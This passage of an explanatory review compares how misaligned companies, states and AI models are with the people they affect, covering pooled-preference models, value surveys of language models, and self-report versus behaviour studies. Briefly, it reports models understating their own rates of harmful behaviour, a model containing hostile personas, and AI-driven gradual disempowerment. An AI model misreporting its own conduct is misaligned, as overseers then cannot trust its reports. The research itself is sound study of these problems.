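| Outcome | Sales | Engineering | Company | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch after testing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.938 | 0.90 |
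| Launch early | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Cancel the product | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

For an early launch, the rule gives √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03. The three results add up to 0.96, and dividing each one by this total gives the company's probabilities.

A researcher can also use the rule to trace an outcome to the members. Sales puts the odds of an early launch against a tested one at 1 to 10, and engineering puts them at 1 to 90. The company's odds are the geometric mean of the two, 1 to 30. If customers want only tested products, the company's misalignment comes mostly from sales, and the researcher can calculate how much it would fall if engineering had more influence.

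### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues define a member's satisfaction with an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. Satisfaction is close to 0 for outcomes the member strongly favours and very negative for those it opposes. A member gains from joining if its average satisfaction is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

Acting alone, sales would average 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01 = −0.358. In the company it averages −0.318, a gain of 0.04, and engineering gains the same amount. Each department gives up most of its chance of getting its second choice, and in return the other department makes the shared favourite more likely.

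Under the simple average, each department would get −0.445 and lose by joining. Lee and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Averaging this way is equivalent to letting a randomly chosen member decide, which can be very bad for anyone who strongly disagrees with that member.

They also prove that two members who disagree cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. If one gives a launch a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.7, the pooled probability is about 0.82, which is worse for the member who gave it 0.9. With three or more outcomes everyone can gain, as the departments do, but some sets of members are so incompatible that at least one loses however much influence each has.

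A department can also gain without the people in it gaining. Suppose sales consists of two equally influential teams whose pooled probabilities equal those given for sales in the table.

| | Launch after testing | Launch early | Cancel | Satisfaction alone | Satisfaction in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | −0.742 | −0.816 |
| Team 2 | 0.984 | 0.010 | 0.006 | −0.093 | −0.319 |
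| Sales as a whole | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | −0.358 | −0.318 |

The sales department gains from being part of the company, but each sales team would do better alone. A misalignment score that compared the company only with its departments would not reflect this. The same could happen when a state consults regional governments instead of their residents.

The model's main weakness for measurement is that one cannot identify a collective's members from its behaviour. Lee and colleagues prove that one can split any agent in the model into any number of different sub-agents that combine to produce the same behaviour. Someone who observed only the company's launches could not tell whether it had two departments or twenty, or what each wanted. They would need other evidence, such as interviews, internal votes or, for a team of AI agents, tests of each agent alone. They would also need to estimate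 each member's influence. In the simulated consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied, an agent whose emails the others ignored had little influence, whatever its job title.

Real groups may not combine their members' goals by multiplication. A manager may overrule everyone, or a board may vote. The measure of satisfaction is also questionable, because it uses the same numbers for what a member expects and what the member wants. The model therefore can't represent an engineer who thinks an early launch is likely but dreads it.

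Even so, the model shows how a group can change internally while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Lee and colleagues consider a language model made up of helpful and hostile personas. If developers strengthen a helpful persona but the language model's overall behaviour barely changes, a hostile persona must also have gained influence, unless another helpful one lost some. Similarly, if a company gave its safety team more say but behaved almost as before, it would be worth finding out whose influence had offset the change.

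### The case for a general theory

Lee and colleagues' model is an early attempt at a mathematical theory of agents made of other agents, such as states made of citizens or corporations made of departments. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Kulveit argues that alignment research lacks a good theory of this kind and badly needs one. Kulveit compares this gap to the study of conflict before game theory, when military strategists, gamblers and moral philosophers each understood part of the subject but had no common mathematics.

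Kulveit wants a theory to meet three requirements. It should describe the whole and its members as the same kind of object, so that it also applies at the next level up or down. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at its members' expense. Finally, its objects should have something like goals and beliefs.

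Lee and colleagues' model clearly meets the requirement about levels, since it represents teams, departments and companies all as sets of probabilities. It also represents goals, but doesn't separate them from beliefs. It describes real situations less well, because its members have fixed preferences and join or stay out according to a formula.

Kulveit gives the example of a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal. If it succeeds, the employees' goals move towards the company's. In Lee and colleagues' model, the employees' fit with the company and their satisfaction could then both improve without any change in how the company treats them. Kulveit would like a theory for judging whether a whole is kind to its parts, and whether the parts' values changed in a way we would consider fair. The condition that every member gains is a start, but it takes the members' values as given,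 so it can't be used to distinguish fair persuasion from propaganda. Congruence has the same limitation.

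## Comparing a company, a state and an AI model

Someone who worries about privacy may want to know whether a company, a government or an AI model violates it most. The scores described so far aren't enough alone to settle this, because a legislature's earth mover's distance, a company's ESG rating and an AI team's ethics grade concern different people and decisions and use different scales. The value survey is the closest to a common instrument, since a language model can answer the same questions as a person.

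### Giving AI models the surveys people answer

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from American opinion polls and compared models' answers with those of different groups of Americans. The same year, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those of people in different countries. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use their method.

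Wightman and colleagues applied it in August 2026 to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and took its most common answer. They then compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, leaving out eight questions that some models would not answer. For a question with *R* possible answers, the match between a person and a model is

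match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ *R*

If a person answers 2 on a five-point question and a model answers 4, their match score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Answers at opposite ends of the scale still score 0.2, because the largest possible gap is 4 and the formula divides by 5.

The models' average scores across people and questions ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. The table shows how much better, on average, they matched some groups than others.

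| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable with their income | People least comfortable with it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

The models matched Muslims least well of any social group, at 0.035 below the average. They also matched unemployed and less educated people worse than others. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional views on subjects such as same-sex couples may explain the religious gaps. A difference of 0.035 is small, less than a fifth of a point on a five-point question, but the pattern was similar across models.

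The choice of questions affects who seems left out. On the full set of questions, a person's country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well a model matched them. On the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less for most of the models.

A model can also score well by avoiding strong opinions. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 gets an average match of 0.76, while one that always answers 5 gets 0.60. The two models with the highest scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, were also the ones that tended to pick the midpoint, so their high scores are weak evidence that they share people's values.

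### Whether the questions measure the same thing

Comparing people's answers with a model's makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that researchers must test for it before they treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, ran such a test with 56 models. Personality questionnaires often include items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed more with one also tended to agree more with the other, which suggests they favoured one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

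To separate the two effects, let *F* be a model's average answer to items that point towards a trait, *B* its average answer to items that point away from it, and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Then:

trait = *m* + (*F* − *B*)/2

response bias = (*F* + *B*)/2 − *m*

A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item, on a scale from 1 to 5, has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give it a trait score of 4. Response bias explained 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people. Bias was lower in the most capable models but did not disappear.

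Value surveys can fail this test between countries too, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, notes that researchers dispute how strict the requirement should be. For models, the problem goes beyond translation or culture. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that a model's apparent similarity to people changed with how the researcher prompted it and the method for choosing its words. Two common measures of distance also correlated only weakly with each other.

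Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, so their percentages may not apply to values. Still, their results give reason to trust the gaps between groups in the European study more than the ranking of models. Each gap comes from comparing one model's answers with those of different groups, so the model's answering habits are the same in each comparison. A habit of choosing high numbers could still favour groups that do the same.

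### Whether survey answers predict conduct

Even if the questions worked equally well for people and models, a misalignment score should reflect what an agent does. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, then had them choose between actions in 3,000 everyday situations from Reddit posts. The values that models endorsed in the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind their choices. The questionnaire was not a good guide to people's choices either, with a correlation of 0.41 among 47 people.

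In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for models using real requests from users. They measured how likely eight models were to give replies that people had linked to particular values. The ranking of values from this test correlated at about 0.3 with the models' questionnaire answers, while two versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74 with each other. So a model can give consistent answers across questionnaires without acting on them.

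One possible reason is that researchers borrowed these questionnaires from human psychology. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used a questionnaire written about things that language models do, such as refusing too often, and the answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models picked their own most common behaviour from a list 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

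More specific questions predict behavior better under some conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models what they intended to do in a particular task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. On three of the four tasks, the correlation between stated intentions and behavior averaged 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) but remained for honesty. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire first, so the test with separate conversations is closer to ordinary use.

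A model's correct prediction of its own behaviour may not show that it knows anything about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) showed models the exact items from tests of their behaviour and asked them to predict their own results. The predictions correlated at 0.24 with what the models did, compared with 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". The main effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than they did for AI agents in general.

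A model's survey answers seem most like a company's mission statement. They are worth recording, but comparing them with a company's conduct or a state's laws will probably make the model look too good.

### What to hold fixed

A hypothetical dispute over personal data shows what a fair comparison requires. A company that runs a weather app sells its users' locations to advertisers, a state's police get location records from phone companies without a warrant, and an AI model that runs errands for people passes their location to outside services without asking. A researcher describes all three practices to the same 1,000 adults and asks how much each one obstructs what they want. The figures here and in the next table are invented.

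| | Completely | Partly | Not at all | Agent-to-population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Company | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.55 |
| State | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.50 |

The scores count "partly" as 0.5. They are comparable because the researcher used the same people, the same decision (passing on someone's location without consent), the same kind of evidence (conduct) and the same scale for the company, the state and the AI model. Changing any of these can change the ranking.

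| What the researcher changes | AI model | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| People: only each agent's own users or citizens | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Decision: using locations to choose adverts | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Evidence: official statements and the model's own answers | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Scale: "partly" counts as 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The model and the company score better when judged by their own users, because people who object strongly have stopped using them or never started. Few citizens can avoid the state that way, so its score stays the same. When the evidence is official statements, the state scores worst because it is the most candid. Its law openly permits the practice, while the company's privacy policy is vague and the model's stated rule is to ask first. Ranking the three by conduct reverses this order.

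Changing the scale moves the state from last to first because opinion about the police is divided, while most people object only partly to the company and the AI model. Either scale is valid, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results.

The evidence also has to be equally good for each agent. ESG agencies often disagree about what a company has done, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. The researcher should therefore check the company's data sales directly and test the model in the form people use.

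Each score should also appear next to the lowest score the agent could achieve. Suppose the company could lower its score to 0.05 by asking for consent, but the state could lower its score only to 0.40 by requiring warrants, because many people want the police to act quickly. The company could then avoid far more of its conflict than the state could, although their current scores are almost the same.

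Many studies of AI alignment leave out details needed to compare an AI model with a company or a state. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour. Annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align, such as safety or fairness, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". Many papers also did not define whose judgments counted, or used "values" to mean whatever the researchers had data on. Dönmez and Falenska recommend stating what is being aligned, to what and for whom.

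The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some papers may give the missing details in the full text. But Dönmez and Falenska read the papers on values, morals and culture closely and found similar gaps there, so short abstracts are unlikely to fully explain the gaps. The review covers only papers from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language technology.

### Reach and the difficulty of leaving

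Two agents with the same score can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the company, the model and the state each score 0.3 among the people they affect. If the company's app has 2 million users, the model has 10 million users and the state has 50 million residents, the conflicts are equivalent to completely obstructing 0.6 million, 3 million and 15 million people.

How easily people can leave also matters. Someone can delete a weather app in a minute, but may have to emigrate to escape a state's police. An AI model seems closer to the app because there are several to choose from, but a user who objects to one model's priorities may find much the same in the next. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested showed almost the same value priorities in everyday situations, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair. People may also have no choice about a model that their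 bank or employer uses.

The consequences differ too. An advertiser who knows where someone was last night can show them an advert, while the police can arrest them.

It seems better to report the score, the number of people affected and the severity of the harm separately than to multiply them together. If they were multiplied, a company's total would rise whenever it gained users, even if it treated each user the same as before. A small company that ruined a few hundred lives would also have a lower total than a large one that mildly annoyed millions.

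### Agents that stop needing people

A fair comparison can also go out of date. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and states through many small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. People influence these systems partly through deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence can weaken.

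In the location example, the state needs police officers to collect the records and workers to pay taxes. Officers can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and workers can strike. A state that used AI for policing and got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to care whether either group objected. A company that needed few staff could likewise ignore objections that it once had to take seriously to keep its best engineers.

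If this is right, a low misalignment score may reflect an agent's dependence on people rather than its goals. Researchers could track dependence alongside the score, for example by measuring the share of a state's revenue that comes from taxing wages. If that share fell while the score stayed the same, the score would be a less reliable predictor of the state's future conduct. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this link but do not measure it, so it is unknown how quickly conduct would change as dependence fell.

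The reply *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that gradual disempowerment is an important separate risk. It argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people, both of which are familiar dangers. It says that one exception deserves some consideration, a case in which AI systems are moderately misaligned but do not seek power.

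Much of the disagreement depends on whom the AI systems in a ministry or company would serve. If they served the minister or the owners, those people would gain power and everyone else would lose it. If they served the institution itself, even the people nominally in charge might lose control of it.

Repeatedly scoring an agent against its leaders and, separately, against the public could help researchers tell these outcomes apart. Suppose a company starts with a misalignment score of 0.1 for its owners and 0.3 for the public. A move to 0.1 and 0.6 would suggest that the owners had gained at everyone else's expense. A move to 0.5 and 0.6 would suggest that the owners were losing control too. The public is worse off in both cases, so the reply is a reason to measure more groups of people.

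### How much misalignment is acceptable

No agent will score 0 in a population whose members disagree, so anyone who acts on a score must decide how much misalignment to tolerate. The European Union's AI Act already requires such decisions for some AI systems. The risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not fully settle how to judge this. The risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves it to organizations, communities and regulators to decide how much risk to tolerate.

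In *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), the remaining risk is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

- **Limited:** there are credible limits to the harm. This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can reverse it.
- **Justified:** the people responsible can publicly defend tolerating the risk, taking into account who bears it and who had the power to accept it.
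- **Modifiable:** people can revise the judgment when circumstances change.

Van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground. Children will sometimes fall, but designers can limit the height and soften the ground. They should also ask which children are most exposed, and reassess the playground if hotter summers make the slide hot enough to burn people.

On this account, no single cut-off would suit every agent. Suppose the weather app scores 0.6 because most people dislike its adverts, which they can turn off. A rival scores 0.02, but the 2% who object are people whose violent former partners can buy their location. With a cut-off of 0.3, the rival would pass and the weather app would fail, although the rival's conduct is much harder to defend. Majority approval would not be a reliable test either, because people may accept a practice when they lack information or have no realistic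 alternative.

The conditions are a useful list of what to examine, but they don't settle the hardest judgments. Two people can agree on how many users a practice endangers and still disagree about whether the limits are credible. Van Lier and colleagues wrote the framework for robots that keep learning after their release, and they leave its use for language models to future work.

The framework would be even harder to apply to a state. It involves introducing a robot in stages, with experts and the people affected deciding at each stage whether to continue, and it relies on being able to adapt or withdraw the robot. Nobody can withdraw a state while its problems are fixed, and a government may control the bodies that judge its conduct. Independent courts and elections provide some of this oversight and correction, so a state that weakens them makes its remaining misalignment less acceptable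 even if its score stays the same.
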